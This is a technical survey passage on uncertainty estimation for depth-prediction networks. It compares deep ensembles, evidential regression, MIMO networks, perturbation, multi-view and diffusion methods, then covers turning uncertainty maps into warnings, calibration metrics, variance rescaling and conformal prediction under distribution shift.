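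## Alternatives to dropout: ensembles, evidential regression and other methods

Training several networks separately also produces a spread of predictions without dropout, as does changing a single network's input, its internal features or the camera's viewpoint. Evidential regression instead trains one network to output its model uncertainty in a single pass.

### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed deep ensembles in 2017. A deep ensemble consists of several copies of the same network, each trained independently from different random starting weights and with the training data in a different random order. Each member predicts its own mean and variance. For a new image, the prediction is the average of the members' means. The total variance is the average of the predicted variances plus the variance of the means, as for dropout passes. *Probabilistic MIMO U-Net*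 (Baumann, Roßberg and Schmitt, 2023) gives this formula without the square on the difference between each member's mean and the average. The square is needed because the unsquared differences always add up to zero.

Networks trained from different starting weights tend to give more varied predictions than one network under different dropout masks. The loss of a large network has many separate low regions, and the starting weights and data order determine which one gradient descent reaches. The masked versions of a dropout network all share one set of learned weights, and training pushes them toward the same answers because the loss averages over masks. Baumann and colleagues, citing Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, describe MC dropout as covering a single peak of the posterior and ensembles as covering several. If one ensemble member relied mostly on outlines to judge the distance of a chair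 and another mostly on texture, they would agree on chairs but could disagree on the harp.

Networks with different weights can still make the same predictions, though. For example, swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes a network's weights but not its output. Ensemble members also share their training data and design, so they share many errors, such as the 3.5 m at the chair's outline.

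Running five networks takes about as long as running one network five times (Baumann and colleagues measured 14 ms for both), but an ensemble needs more training and memory. In *Deep Evidential Regression*, Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019) trained ensembles of up to 50 U-Nets on NYU Depth V2. Going from five members to fifty increased the number of weights from 39 million to 392 million and reduced the RMSE from 0.023 to 0.022, in units of inverse depth, which the networks predicted instead of metres. A small ensemble thus gives nearly all of the gain in accuracy, but its variance is a noisy estimate, with a relative error of about 71% for five members by the formula for dropout passes.

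Ensemble members can share most of their weights to save memory. In a BatchEnsemble, all members use the same weight matrices, and each rescales them with a few small vectors of its own. Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze (2026), in *UfM*, measured how much memory and energy ten members add on a processor for robots. An ordinary ensemble needed 1,245 MB of extra memory and 1,857 millijoules (mJ) of extra energy per image. A BatchEnsemble needed only 2 MB but still 1,580 mJ, because it also runs the network ten times.

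### Whether an ensemble is Bayesian

Researchers disagree about how to classify ensembles. Amini and colleagues list them under Bayesian deep learning, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* calls them frequentist, and *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Dense Regression* (Mi, Wang and colleagues, 2019) calls them non-probabilistic.

An ensemble can be seen as approximately Bayesian because exact Bayesian prediction averages over all plausible weights, and an ensemble covers more of them than a method confined to one peak of the posterior if its members land in different peaks. But a Bayesian average weights each setting by its posterior probability, while an ensemble counts all members equally, however likely gradient descent was to reach them. An ensemble also represents each peak by a single point and ignores its width.

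An ensemble can understate model uncertainty where dropout overstates it, as in the one-weight model used earlier. Without dropout, that model's squared error has a single minimum, at the average label. Every ensemble member ends up there whatever its starting weight, so the ensemble's variance is zero. The true posterior variance after 100 examples is 0.01, and the dropout variance was 1.

In this model, adding fresh random noise of variance 1 to each member's training labels corrects the fault. The average label then varies between members with variance 1/N, where N is the number of examples, and the members' weights have the same variance as the posterior. Osband's group extended this idea to neural networks by adding to each member a fixed random function that serves as a draw from the prior. In deep networks, the match with the posterior is no longer exact. Ordinary deep ensembles add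 neither the label noise nor the random function, so the size of their disagreement depends on the optimizer and the starting weights as well as on the data.

### Evidential regression

Amini and colleagues replaced the sampled networks with a second layer of probability. An ordinary heteroscedastic network outputs one mean μ and one variance σ² for each pixel. An evidential network treats both as unknown and outputs a distribution over them:

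$$y \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2), \qquad \mu \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\gamma, \frac{\sigma^2}{\nu}\right), \qquad \sigma^2 \sim \text{Inverse-Gamma}(\alpha,\beta).$$

The joint distribution of μ and σ² is called the Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution. The inverse-gamma part is a distribution over positive numbers, and for a given average variance it becomes narrower as α grows. The network has four output maps, one each for γ, ν, α and β. A softplus function keeps ν and β positive. For α, 1 is added to the softplus output to keep α above 1, which makes the average variance finite.

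The average of ν measurements with variance σ² has a variance of σ²/ν, so ν acts like the number of imaginary measurements behind the predicted mean. In the same sense, 2α counts the imaginary measurements behind the variance. The network needs no sampling to turn its four outputs into a prediction and two uncertainties. The prediction is γ. The aleatoric variance is the average of σ², and the epistemic variance is the variance of μ:

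$$\text{aleatoric variance} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}, \qquad \text{epistemic variance} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}.$$

If a pixel has γ = 3 m, ν = 4, α = 3 and β = 0.2 square metres, its aleatoric variance is 0.2/2 = 0.1 square metres and its epistemic variance is a quarter of that, 0.025 square metres.

To train the network, Amini and colleagues average over every possible μ and σ². The result is a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian, with centre γ, squared width β(1 + ν)/(να) and 2α degrees of freedom. Fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails. The loss for one pixel is the negative logarithm of this density:

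$$\mathcal{L}_{t} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{\pi}{\nu} - \alpha\log\Omega + \left(\alpha+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\log\!\big((y-\gamma)^2\nu+\Omega\big) + \log\frac{\Gamma(\alpha)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\frac{1}{2})},$$

where Ω = 2β(1 + ν) and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. To this they add an evidence penalty, so that the network doesn't claim much evidence where it is wrong:

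$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{t} + \lambda\,|y-\gamma|\,(2\nu+\alpha).$$

The penalty is zero for a perfect prediction and grows with both the error and the predicted evidence. Its strength, λ, has to be tuned. In a test on a simple curve, a weaker penalty shrank the epistemic uncertainty outside the training range toward zero, and a stronger one inflated it. The depth network used λ = 0.1.

Evidential regression needs little computation. The evidential U-Net had 119 more weights than the ordinary one, out of 7.8 million, and took 3 ms per image, compared with 10 ms for a five-member ensemble and 31 ms for five dropout passes. Accuracy was similar, with an RMSE of 0.024 for the evidential network, 0.023 for the ensemble and 0.031 for dropout.

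But the penalty only acts on training images, so it cannot directly lower the evidence for a harp if none of those images contains one. In their reply to reviewers, Amini and colleagues agree that epistemic uncertainty is not guaranteed to be high far from the training data. They rely on experiments to show that it usually rises there.

### Why the epistemic output is a heuristic

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, by Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, shows that the loss cannot determine the two uncertainties. A Student-t distribution has three parameters, but the network outputs four numbers. The density depends on β and ν only through the combination β(1 + ν)/ν, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other. Both of these outputs give exactly the same predicted distribution of depths when α = 3:

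| ν | β | β(1 + ν)/ν | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.100 | 0.125 |

80% of the variance is attributed to the data in one row and to the model in the other. Any depth measurement has the same likelihood under both rows, so depth measurements cannot show which split is correct.

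The penalty does not usefully resolve this ambiguity. At any pixel with an error, it is lower for a smaller ν. If β shrinks with ν so that the combination stays constant, the penalty falls while the likelihood is unchanged. The epistemic share of the total variance is 1/(1 + ν), so attributing more of the variance to epistemic uncertainty lowers the loss, whatever the data are.

In practice, training stops long before ν reaches zero, and the epistemic output often looks sensible. To find out why, Meinert and colleagues trained 50 small networks on 1,000 noisy points from the curve y = x³ and followed the outputs during training. The penalty pushes ν down in proportion to the current error. Where the network fits the curve slowly, the error stays large for longer, so ν falls further than where it fits quickly. The final ν therefore mostly reflects the errors of the first few passes through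 the data, and the epistemic output reflects how fast the network learned each part of the curve.

A second effect keeps ν from collapsing. While the predicted distribution is too narrow, the likelihood term widens it, which favours a smaller ν, as the penalty does. Once the distribution is too wide, the likelihood term counters the decrease in ν, to a degree that depends on λ, until the width is right. By then the errors are small, so the penalty is weak. When the researchers added a similar penalty to simpler distributions, ν usually fell to almost exactly zero, even with a very small λ. The extra parameters make training stable enough to be useful, although they also make the uncertainty ambiguous.

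Learning speed is a reasonable stand-in for model uncertainty in some cases. A network usually learns rare objects late, so a harp that appears in a few training images would probably get a low ν. But noisy labels also produce large errors. Another test used a flat line with one narrow spike, with noise variance 100 times higher to the right of the spike than to the left. The epistemic estimate was lopsided because it included some of the noise. Dividing the error in the penalty by the predicted width made the estimate roughly symmetrical.

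The aleatoric output was wrong too. On the cubic curve, the true noise had a standard deviation of 3 everywhere, but the formula gave a peak of only about 0.7. The width of the Student-t distribution was close to 3. Meinert and colleagues therefore propose using that width for aleatoric uncertainty and 1/√ν for epistemic uncertainty:

$$u_{\text{al}} = \sqrt{\frac{\beta(1+\nu)}{\alpha\nu}}, \qquad u_{\text{ep}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\nu}}.$$

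The second is a unitless ratio, so it can rank pixels but cannot serve as an error bar in metres. They do not claim these definitions solve the problem, and they suspect that no method of this kind can separate the two uncertainties exactly by minimizing a loss.

On NYU Depth V2, the original epistemic output was nearly the same as the Student-t width. To test whether the evidential loss was needed, Meinert and colleagues trained the depth network with the ordinary Gaussian NLL and used its predicted standard deviation as if it were epistemic uncertainty. The standard deviation was well calibrated after 26,000 training steps. After 45,000 steps it was less well calibrated but better at separating indoor images from ApolloScape's driving scenes.

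This result undermines the usual explanation of evidential regression's success on OOD images, since a plain variance output gained the same ability just by training for longer. The overfitting that Jordahn's group described may be the reason. It shrinks the variances on familiar inputs, but the loss doesn't constrain the variances on driving scenes, so the gap between the two can widen as calibration gets worse. Two stopping points are too few to establish a general trend, but they do show that a comparison between uncertainty methods can depend on when each network stopped training.

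Meinert and colleagues still consider the method valuable where high uncertainty only means that a person makes the decision instead. Such a system needs to rank outputs correctly by uncertainty, but the variances themselves need not be accurate. Its threshold will depend on the learning rate, the length of training and λ, and needs checking whenever any of these changes.

### A repair for stalled training

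Ye, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression*, fix a different fault. The network computes α as 1 + softplus(o), where o is the raw output of its last layer. If o is very negative, α is close to 1 and the aleatoric variance β/(α − 1) is very large. At o = −10 and β = 0.2, it is about 4,400 square metres. The softplus function is also almost flat there, so it multiplies every gradient on o by about 0.00005. Training therefore can't move o out of this region, and the pixel's variance stays far too large.

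Ye and colleagues add another term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_U = -\lambda_1\,|y-\gamma|\,\log\!\big(e^{\alpha-1}-1\big).$$

The logarithm undoes the softplus and equals o, so the gradient on o is −λ₁|y − γ| however close α is to 1. Each training step then raises α in proportion to the error.

They tested the term on NYU Depth V2, measuring calibration error as the average gap between stated and observed confidence levels. When they deliberately started the networks in the flat region, the error was 0.226 for standard evidential regression and 0.024 with the new term. From an ordinary start, the errors were 0.137 and 0.029. The flat-region result confirms the diagnosis, but the improvement from an ordinary start is less convincing because Amini and colleagues had reported 0.033 for standard evidential regression on the same task, about a quarter of what Ye's group measured.

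The new term also counteracts the original penalty, which lowers α where the error is large. If λ₁ is at least as large as λ, the two terms together always push α up, and only the part of the penalty that acts on ν still reduces the evidence. The new term doesn't resolve Meinert's objection either, because it contains neither β nor ν, so these parameters can still trade off against each other.

### Several networks inside one

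A multi-input multi-output (MIMO) network is meant to provide an ensemble's disagreement from a single forward pass. Large networks often have spare capacity, and some lose little accuracy when 70–80% of their weights are removed. Havasi and colleagues used this capacity to train several subnetworks within one image classifier, and Baumann and colleagues adapted the idea to dense regression.

The MIMO U-Net has a separate first and last stage for each subnetwork and a shared core. During training, each subnetwork receives a different image and predicts only that image's depth map. Features from the other images don't help with this, so the subnetworks learn to use different parts of the core. At test time, all of them receive the same image, and the differences between their outputs serve as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Each subnetwork also predicts a Laplace scale for the aleatoric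 uncertainty.

The subnetworks tend to learn at different speeds. Baumann and colleagues therefore give more weight to whichever has had the larger loss over the last ten steps, which lowered the average error from 0.026 to 0.020. The table compares the methods on NYU Depth V2, again in units of inverse depth:

| Method | Predictions per pixel | Weights | Time | Average error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
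| MIMO U-Net | 2 | 7.38 million | 4 ms | 0.020 | 0.041 |
| MC dropout | 5 | 7.44 million | 14 ms | 0.020 | 0.038 |
| Deep ensemble | 5 | 37.20 million | 14 ms | 0.012 | 0.031 |
| Evidential regression | 1 | 7.44 million | 4 ms | 0.019 | 0.037 |

The MIMO network is as fast as the evidential one but much less accurate than the ensemble. Giving the subnetworks the same training image 70% of the time reduced its average error to 0.014, but the subnetworks became more alike and the epistemic uncertainty was too low.

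Adding subnetworks can reduce accuracy because they share the capacity of one core. In a second task, predicting vegetation from radar images, going from two subnetworks to four raised the average error from 0.121 to 0.129. With only two, however, the epistemic variance depends entirely on the difference between their predictions. If both happen to predict the same wrong depth for a pixel of the harp, the epistemic variance there is zero.

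### Perturbing a trained network

All the methods so far require special training. Mi and colleagues instead estimate uncertainty for networks that others have already trained and released, sometimes without the training code. They run the network several times, each time with a slight perturbation, and use the variance of its outputs as the estimate. They either flip or rotate the image and undo the change on the output, or apply random noise or dropout in an intermediate layer. Flips and rotations work even if the user can only submit images and read the results.

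The variance measures sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes under a small disturbance. To connect it with error, Mi and colleagues prove a bound. Let Z be the perturbed prediction, Y the true depth and C the distance between the average of Z and Y. For any margin t larger than C,

$$P(|Z-Y|\ge t) \le \frac{\mathrm{Var}[Z]}{(t-C)^2}.$$

If the variance is 0.01 square metres and C is 0.5 m, the chance of an error of 1 m or more is at most 4%. But C is an unknown error that the bound doesn't limit. A network that consistently predicts 3 m for a surface at 5 m has a low variance and a C of 2 m.

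The perturbation also has to be mild, because if it makes the predictions much worse, the variance mostly reflects that damage. For this reason, Mi and colleagues did not rotate depth images by 90 degrees, since a depth network relies on the image being upright. That left flipping, which gives only two samples, the original image and its mirror image.

On NYU Depth V2, the flip's variance had a correlation of 0.21 with the error at each pixel. With eight samples, noise and dropout in intermediate layers reached 0.29 and 0.28, compared with 0.13 for MC dropout. The comparison is unfair to MC dropout because the released network has only one dropout layer, near its output. Mi and colleagues expect that a network retrained with dropout in its middle layers would do about as well as their method. They included deep ensembles only in a test on enlarging small photographs. There, disagreement among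 eight networks had a correlation of 0.33 with the error for one network design and 0.21 for another, while a trained variance output reached 0.39 for both.

These methods save training computation but still need several forward passes. As with MC dropout, perturbing only a late layer reduces the computation those passes require.

### Disagreement between camera views

A robot's depth network may place the same chair at different distances in consecutive frames. Sudhakar and colleagues use this inconsistency as an uncertainty signal. Their method, UfM*, runs the network once per frame and groups the predicted points into a few hundred three-dimensional Gaussians, which are blobs with a position, size and shape. It uses the camera's known movement to predict where Gaussians from earlier frames should appear in the new one, and matches those that overlap in the image. The disagreement is the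 squared distance between matched Gaussians, plus a term for their difference in size and shape. UfM* keeps a running average of this value and assigns it to the pixels to produce the uncertainty map.

The method compares predictions from different viewpoints, and it can also switch to a different ensemble member at each frame. Users can add the disagreement between these predictions to a predicted variance or use it alone with an existing model such as Depth Anything V2. Combined with a variance output, the method used 61 mJ per image to estimate uncertainty, about 3% of the energy of a ten-member ensemble. Its uncertainty was also better calibrated than the ensemble's on indoor videos from a dataset not used to train the networks.

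Known camera movement can expose some errors that a single image cannot. Suppose a doll's house is 0.5 m away, but the network predicts 6 m, as if it were a real house. If the camera moves 0.1 m closer, the true distance falls by a fifth and the network might now predict 4.8 m. Measured from the starting point, the predicted distance has changed from 6 m to 4.9 m, although the house has not moved.

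The method cannot detect errors that are consistent in three dimensions. If the network predicts the depth of the wall behind a glass door in every frame, the frames agree, although the nearest surface is the glass. The method also assumes that the scene is static, so a person walking past would look like a depth error. Grouping pixels into blobs loses some fine detail and makes the method underconfident in places, though Sudhakar and colleagues found that this version made fewer overconfident errors than an earlier one that compared individual points.

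### Diffusion models

A diffusion model for depth starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the photograph. Different starting noise gives different depth maps, and their spread estimates the uncertainty. Unlike a Gaussian output, the samples can form two separate groups. At the chair's outline, half of them could put the surface at 2 m and half at 5 m, with none at 3.5 m, where there is no surface.

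A standard diffusion model predicts only the average noise at each step. This works if the steps are very small, but diffusion models for regression often take 20 to 50 larger steps to save time. *Improved Probabilistic Regression Using Diffusion Models* (Kneissl, Bülte and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts a whole distribution for the noise instead. This distribution can be a separate Gaussian for each output value, a mixture of several Gaussians, or one Gaussian with correlations between values.

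They applied this to Marigold, a depth model built from the image generator Stable Diffusion, and tested it on five collections of real images. The correlated version did best overall. It lowered the relative error on NYU Depth V2 from 5.96% to 5.67%. They also measured the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which judges the whole predicted distribution:

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}|X-X'|.$$

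Here X and X′ are independent draws from the predicted distribution and y is the measured value. The first term penalizes draws far from y and the second rewards spread, so a prediction that matches the true distribution gets the lowest score on average. The CRPS on NYU Depth V2 improved slightly, from 11.32 to 11.02, but on one of the other datasets it worsened slightly.

A lower CRPS does not ensure reliable intervals. In a temperature forecasting test, the two versions with the lowest CRPS had 95% intervals that contained the true value only 83% and 84% of the time, compared with 97% for the standard model.

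Sampling takes a lot of computation, since ten depth maps at 20 steps each require 200 passes through a large network. The samples mainly show the ambiguity the model has learned from its data. Kneissl and colleagues also derive an epistemic estimate from the predicted noise distribution, but they leave open whether it can detect unfamiliar inputs.

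## Turning an uncertainty map into a warning

A 640 × 480 depth map comes with 307,200 uncertainty values, whichever method produced them. That is too many to act on directly, so a warning system needs a rule that reduces them to flags, a threshold for that rule, and a response to each flag.

### From pixels to a decision

The simplest rule flags each pixel whose predicted standard deviation exceeds a limit such as 0.5 m. The system can then mask those pixels, discarding their depths. A robot's planner has to treat the gaps as possibly occupied, because treating them as empty could be more dangerous than using the doubtful depths. A fixed limit may also mask most of the distant background, where errors are large but often harmless. Dividing the standard deviation by the predicted depth reduces this problem.

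Other responses apply to the whole image, so they need one score per image. A car can switch to its laser scanner, or a hospital can ask a radiologist to look at a scan. Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Better than Average* that rejecting only part of an image saves a specialist little work, because the specialist still has to review the image.

An image's usual score is the mean over all pixels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Hornauer, Holzbock and Belagiannis, 2023) averages a map of pixel values this way and flags the image if the mean exceeds a threshold τ. The mean suits images that are unfamiliar throughout, such as a harbour shown to a network trained indoors, but a small dangerous region can have little effect on it.

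Suppose a warehouse robot's network predicts a standard deviation of 0.1 m for most pixels in an image and 1.5 m along thin outlines, which make up 1% of the image. In a second image, a crane hook hangs into the aisle. The hook covers 40 × 60 pixels, under 1% of the image, and the network predicts a standard deviation of 2 m there. In a third image there is no hook, but dim light raises the standard deviation of ordinary pixels to 0.13 m.

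| Image | Mean | Maximum | Mean of the top 1% | Highest mean of any 40 × 40 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary aisle | 0.11 m | 1.5 m | 1.5 m | 0.21 m |
| Aisle with the hook | 0.13 m | 2.0 m | 1.9 m | 2.0 m |
| Dim aisle, no hook | 0.14 m | 1.5 m | 1.5 m | 0.23 m |

The mean ranks the dim aisle as more worrying than the one with the hook. Averaging the entropy makes this worse. For a Gaussian, the entropy is log σ plus a constant, so very large values of σ count for less. Dim light raises the mean standard deviation twice as much as the hook does, but raises the mean entropy about eleven times as much. The maximum does register the hook, but a single faulty pixel can determine it. The patch score separates the hook most clearly because outlines are thin and the hook is not. (The last column assumes that at most one straight outline, three pixels wide, crosses any patch.)

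Averaging only the pixels above a fixed threshold can lower the score when uncertainty grows. With a threshold of 1 m and only one pixel above it, at 3 m, the score is 3 m. If another pixel then rises from 0.9 to 1.1 m, it enters the average and the score falls to 2.05 m.

Guarino and colleagues compared such scores for MC dropout in segmentation. In 6 of 10 tests on OOD images, the mean performed close to random guessing. It did well where uncertainty rose across much of the image, for example when a network trained on video-game streets was given real ones. No score was best in every test, and the ranking changed when the task was to find bad segmentations instead of unfamiliar images. They also proposed a method that computes several scores for each image, fits a probability distribution to the scores of familiar images, and flags images whose combination of scores is improbable. It was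 among the best methods overall, but it needs a large and representative set of familiar images. The comparison did not include depth estimation, where the mean has another weakness because distant pixels can dominate it, as they did in Kendall and Gal's epistemic maps.

The threshold comes from held-out data. If a team sets it at the 95th percentile of the scores of familiar images, the system will flag about 5% of ordinary images. The team needs no examples of bad images to do this, but it also won't learn how many of them the system will catch. If the held-out images have measured depths, the team can instead choose the threshold at which the error of the unflagged pixels falls below an acceptable limit.

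Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so frames from one drive should not appear in both the training and the held-out set. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, recommend splitting the data by unit of deployment, which for a car might be a city. *Uncertainty quantification for probabilistic machine learning in earth observation using conformal prediction* does this for tree heights in Africa, assigning whole countries to training, calibration or testing.

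### Errors that pixels share

A predicted variance describes one pixel at a time, and the NLL adds up the pixels as if their errors were independent. In a real depth map, if the network misjudges the distance of the hook, nearly all of the hook's pixels are wrong in the same direction. For n pixels whose errors each have variance σ² and a correlation ρ with one another, the variance of the average error is

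$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{n-1}{n}\,\rho\right).$$

The hook covers 2,400 pixels. If each pixel has an error of 0.5 m and the errors are independent, the hook's average distance is accurate to 1 cm. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, it is accurate only to 35 cm. Assuming independence would therefore understate the uncertainty by a factor of 35 for the object the system most needs to locate, even if every pixel's variance were exactly right.

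In *A high-resolution canopy height model of the Earth*, Lang, Jetz and colleagues (2022) report that their global map of tree heights, which is made of tiles 100 km across, has mismatched heights at the tile borders at high northern latitudes. Much of this error appears to be a constant offset between tiles. Averaging over a tile's 100 million pixels would reduce independent errors of 6 m to less than a millimetre, but it would not reduce a constant offset of 2 m.

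Correlation between pixel errors also affects how to interpret coverage. If 90% intervals contain the true depth at 90% of all pixels, the other 10% may be spread evenly across images, or they may be all the pixels in one image out of ten.

A network could predict the correlations as well, but a full table of them for a 640 × 480 map would have about 47 billion entries. Kneissl and colleagues therefore use a compressed version in their correlated noise model. MC dropout and ensembles are a simpler, partial solution, because each pass or member produces a complete depth map. A system can compute the hook's average distance in each map and take the spread of those averages. This preserves the correlations that come from disagreement between networks, but not those from an error they all share.

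### Measuring how well uncertainty ranks errors

A sparsification curve shows how the error of the remaining pixels falls as the system keeps a smaller share of them, discarding the most uncertain first. The best possible curve comes from discarding pixels in order of their true errors, largest first, and the gap between the two curves measures how much the uncertainty ranking could improve. Guarino and colleagues apply the same idea to whole images, where the plot is called a risk-coverage curve.

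AUROC measures how well a score separates bad inputs from good ones, without requiring a threshold. Suppose four familiar images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and two OOD images score 0.4 and 0.6. There are eight ways to pair a familiar image with an OOD image, and the OOD image scores higher in seven of them, so the AUROC is 87.5%.

FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images. A false positive here is an OOD image that passes as normal. A system can have a high AUROC and still a high FPR95. If 80% of OOD images score above every familiar image but the other 20% have the same distribution of scores as familiar images, the AUROC is 90%, yet the system accepts 19% of the OOD images.

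### Ranking and calibration are different properties

All three measures depend only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every standard deviation by ten leaves them unchanged. Calibration depends on the actual values. The next table shows two uncertainty estimates for four equal-sized groups of pixels.

| Group | Actual RMSE | Estimate A | Estimate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.1 m | 0.01 m | 0.46 m |
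| Walls | 0.2 m | 0.02 m | 0.46 m |
| Furniture | 0.4 m | 0.04 m | 0.46 m |
| Outlines | 0.8 m | 0.08 m | 0.46 m |

Estimate A ranks the groups perfectly, so it is useful for masking pixels. Discarding the most uncertain quarter lowers the overall RMSE from 0.46 to 0.26 m. But its error bars are ten times too small, which makes it dangerous to read them as errors in metres. If the errors in each group are Gaussian, its 95% intervals contain the true depth only about 16% of the time. Estimate B has the right size on average, and its 95% intervals contain the true depth at about 93% of all pixels, but at only 74% of outline pixels. It can't rank anything, so it is useless for masking.

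Two kinds of calibration curve are common. In *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018) compare the confidence level of an interval with the share of true values inside it. In *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019) sort the predictions into bins by predicted standard deviation and compare each bin's predicted and actual error.

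Levi and colleagues prefer bins because an uninformative uncertainty estimate can pass the interval test. In their example, the true values follow a standard Gaussian. The network outputs a Cauchy distribution, a bell curve with very heavy tails, whose width is the absolute value of an unrelated random Gaussian number. The ratio of two independent Gaussian numbers follows a Cauchy distribution, so the intervals at every confidence level contain the right share of true values even though their widths are random.

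Their summary measure averages the relative gap over N bins:

$$\mathrm{ENCE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{|\mathrm{RMV}_j-\mathrm{RMSE}_j|}{\mathrm{RMV}_j},$$

where RMV is the square root of the average predicted variance in the bin. Estimate A scores 9 and estimate B scores 0, which is perfect. The bins therefore don't expose B either, and Levi and colleagues recommend also reporting how much the predicted standard deviations vary.

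### Rescaling the variances

Estimate A is easy to repair. As Jordahn's group found for networks that had overfitted, one constant is often enough if the order is right. Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging*, give the factor for the standard deviations directly:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{r_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}},$$

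where r is the residual and m is the number of held-out predictions. This is the value that minimizes the Gaussian NLL on those data. For estimate A it is 10, and for estimate B it is 1, so rescaling leaves B as useless as before.

Laves and colleagues applied this factor to the total variance, which they estimated with a variance output and MC dropout. Their four medical tasks included estimating age from images of the hand and tracking surgical instruments. The unscaled uncertainties were systematically too small, and the single factor corrected them reliably without affecting accuracy. A small neural network trained to do the correction tended to overfit the calibration data. Stopping the training earlier would also have kept the variances from shrinking, but the errors would have been larger. None of these tasks was dense, because the networks output at most six numbers per image.

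The factor multiplies both data and model uncertainty. On familiar held-out images, most of the total may be data uncertainty, so those images are a poor test of whether the model uncertainty for a harp is the right size.

### Intervals with a guarantee

Conformal prediction uses errors on held-out examples to set the width of its intervals, so it doesn't need to assume that errors are Gaussian. For a network with outputs μ and σ, the basic version divides the absolute error |r| by σ for each of n held-out examples and sorts the ratios. With n = 99 and a target of 90%, it takes the 90th smallest ratio, q, and gives every new prediction the interval μ ± qσ. If the new example and the held-out ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, the new ratio is equally likely to take any rank among the 100. The interval then contains the true value with a probability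 of at least 90% even if σ is poor, although a poor σ makes the intervals wider.

Pixels from the same image are not independent calibration examples. *Repairing Shape-Prior Shortcuts in Long-Range Single-Shot Fringe Projection Profilometry* (2026), which measures three-dimensional shapes from projected stripes, nevertheless treats every object pixel as one example. A million pixels from ten images show only ten scenes, so the formal guarantee for independent examples does not carry over directly.

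Angelopoulos, Kohli and colleagues (2022), in *Image-to-Image Regression with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification and Applications in Imaging*, count images instead. Their network predicts a value f for each pixel and two lengths, l and u, for the distances to the lower and upper ends of its interval. Calibration stretches all the lengths by one factor λ, which gives the interval from f − λl to f + λu. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the share of pixels in calibration image i whose true value lies outside its interval. The method chooses the smallest λ for which

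$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\lambda)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}\;\le\;\alpha.$$

The square-root term is a safety margin in case the calibration set is unrepresentative by chance. With α = δ = 0.1 and the 3,474 calibration images of their knee MRI experiment, the margin is 0.018, so at most 8.2% of calibration pixels may lie outside their intervals. With 100 images, as in their microscopy experiment, the margin would be 0.107, which exceeds α, so no λ could satisfy the condition. In practice, they used tighter bounds.

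With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration images, the expected share of a new image's pixels that fall inside their intervals is at least 1 − α. This guarantee holds for any network and any distribution of images, provided that the calibration images are drawn independently from the same distribution as the new image.

That describes an average over images, so it can hold even if nine images are perfect and a tenth is wrong throughout, or if the method misses the same difficult pixels every time. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of intervals that meet a 90% target by covering the easy 90% of pixels and none of the rest. They therefore also report the miss rate separately for pixels with narrow and wide intervals.

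Because l and u determine which pixels get wide intervals, the choice of network output still matters. The group compared a Gaussian standard deviation, a predicted error size, a classifier over possible pixel values, and quantile regression. Quantile regression can, for example, train one output to lie above the true value 95% of the time by penalizing underestimates 19 times as heavily as overestimates of the same size. It gave the narrowest intervals in both experiments that compared the methods. The Gaussian version did badly on the microscope images because its training failed to converge, so that result is weak evidence of how a well-trained variance output would perform.

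Applying one factor to the whole image is a coarse correction. *QUTCC* (2025) lets the calibration vary across the image and reports smaller intervals.

### When new images differ from the calibration images

A new hospital, camera or season breaks the assumption that new images resemble the calibration images. Lawal and colleagues measured the effect of such shifts on seven engineering datasets, which contained tables of numbers rather than images. They tested 95% intervals on data like the training data and then under a hard shift, such as concrete older than any specimen in the training set. Conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of the familiar data in every dataset. Under the hard shift, the average coverage of the 11 methods that always gave an interval was between 40% and 75%, with no systematic difference in how the methods ranked. Ensemble uncertainties still ranked the errors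 correctly but were too small. In such a case, a threshold on the ranking can still be useful even though the intervals fail.

The width of the intervals may not reveal that they cover too few measurements. In *SteelAgent* (2026), which predicts the strength of steel, 90% intervals covered between 37.6% and 91.0% of measurements depending on which data were held out for testing, while their average width stayed between 357 and 412 megapascals.

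One of several recent responses weights each calibration example by how much more common inputs like it have become in the new data. This restores the guarantee if the weights are right and the relation between input and answer has not changed. But when too few calibration examples resemble the new input to support a finite interval, the method abstains. In Lawal's tests it abstained on 85% of points under the hard shift, and using exact weights did not help. For a depth system, abstaining on the harp would be a reasonable warning, but a system that abstains on most images needs another source of depth.

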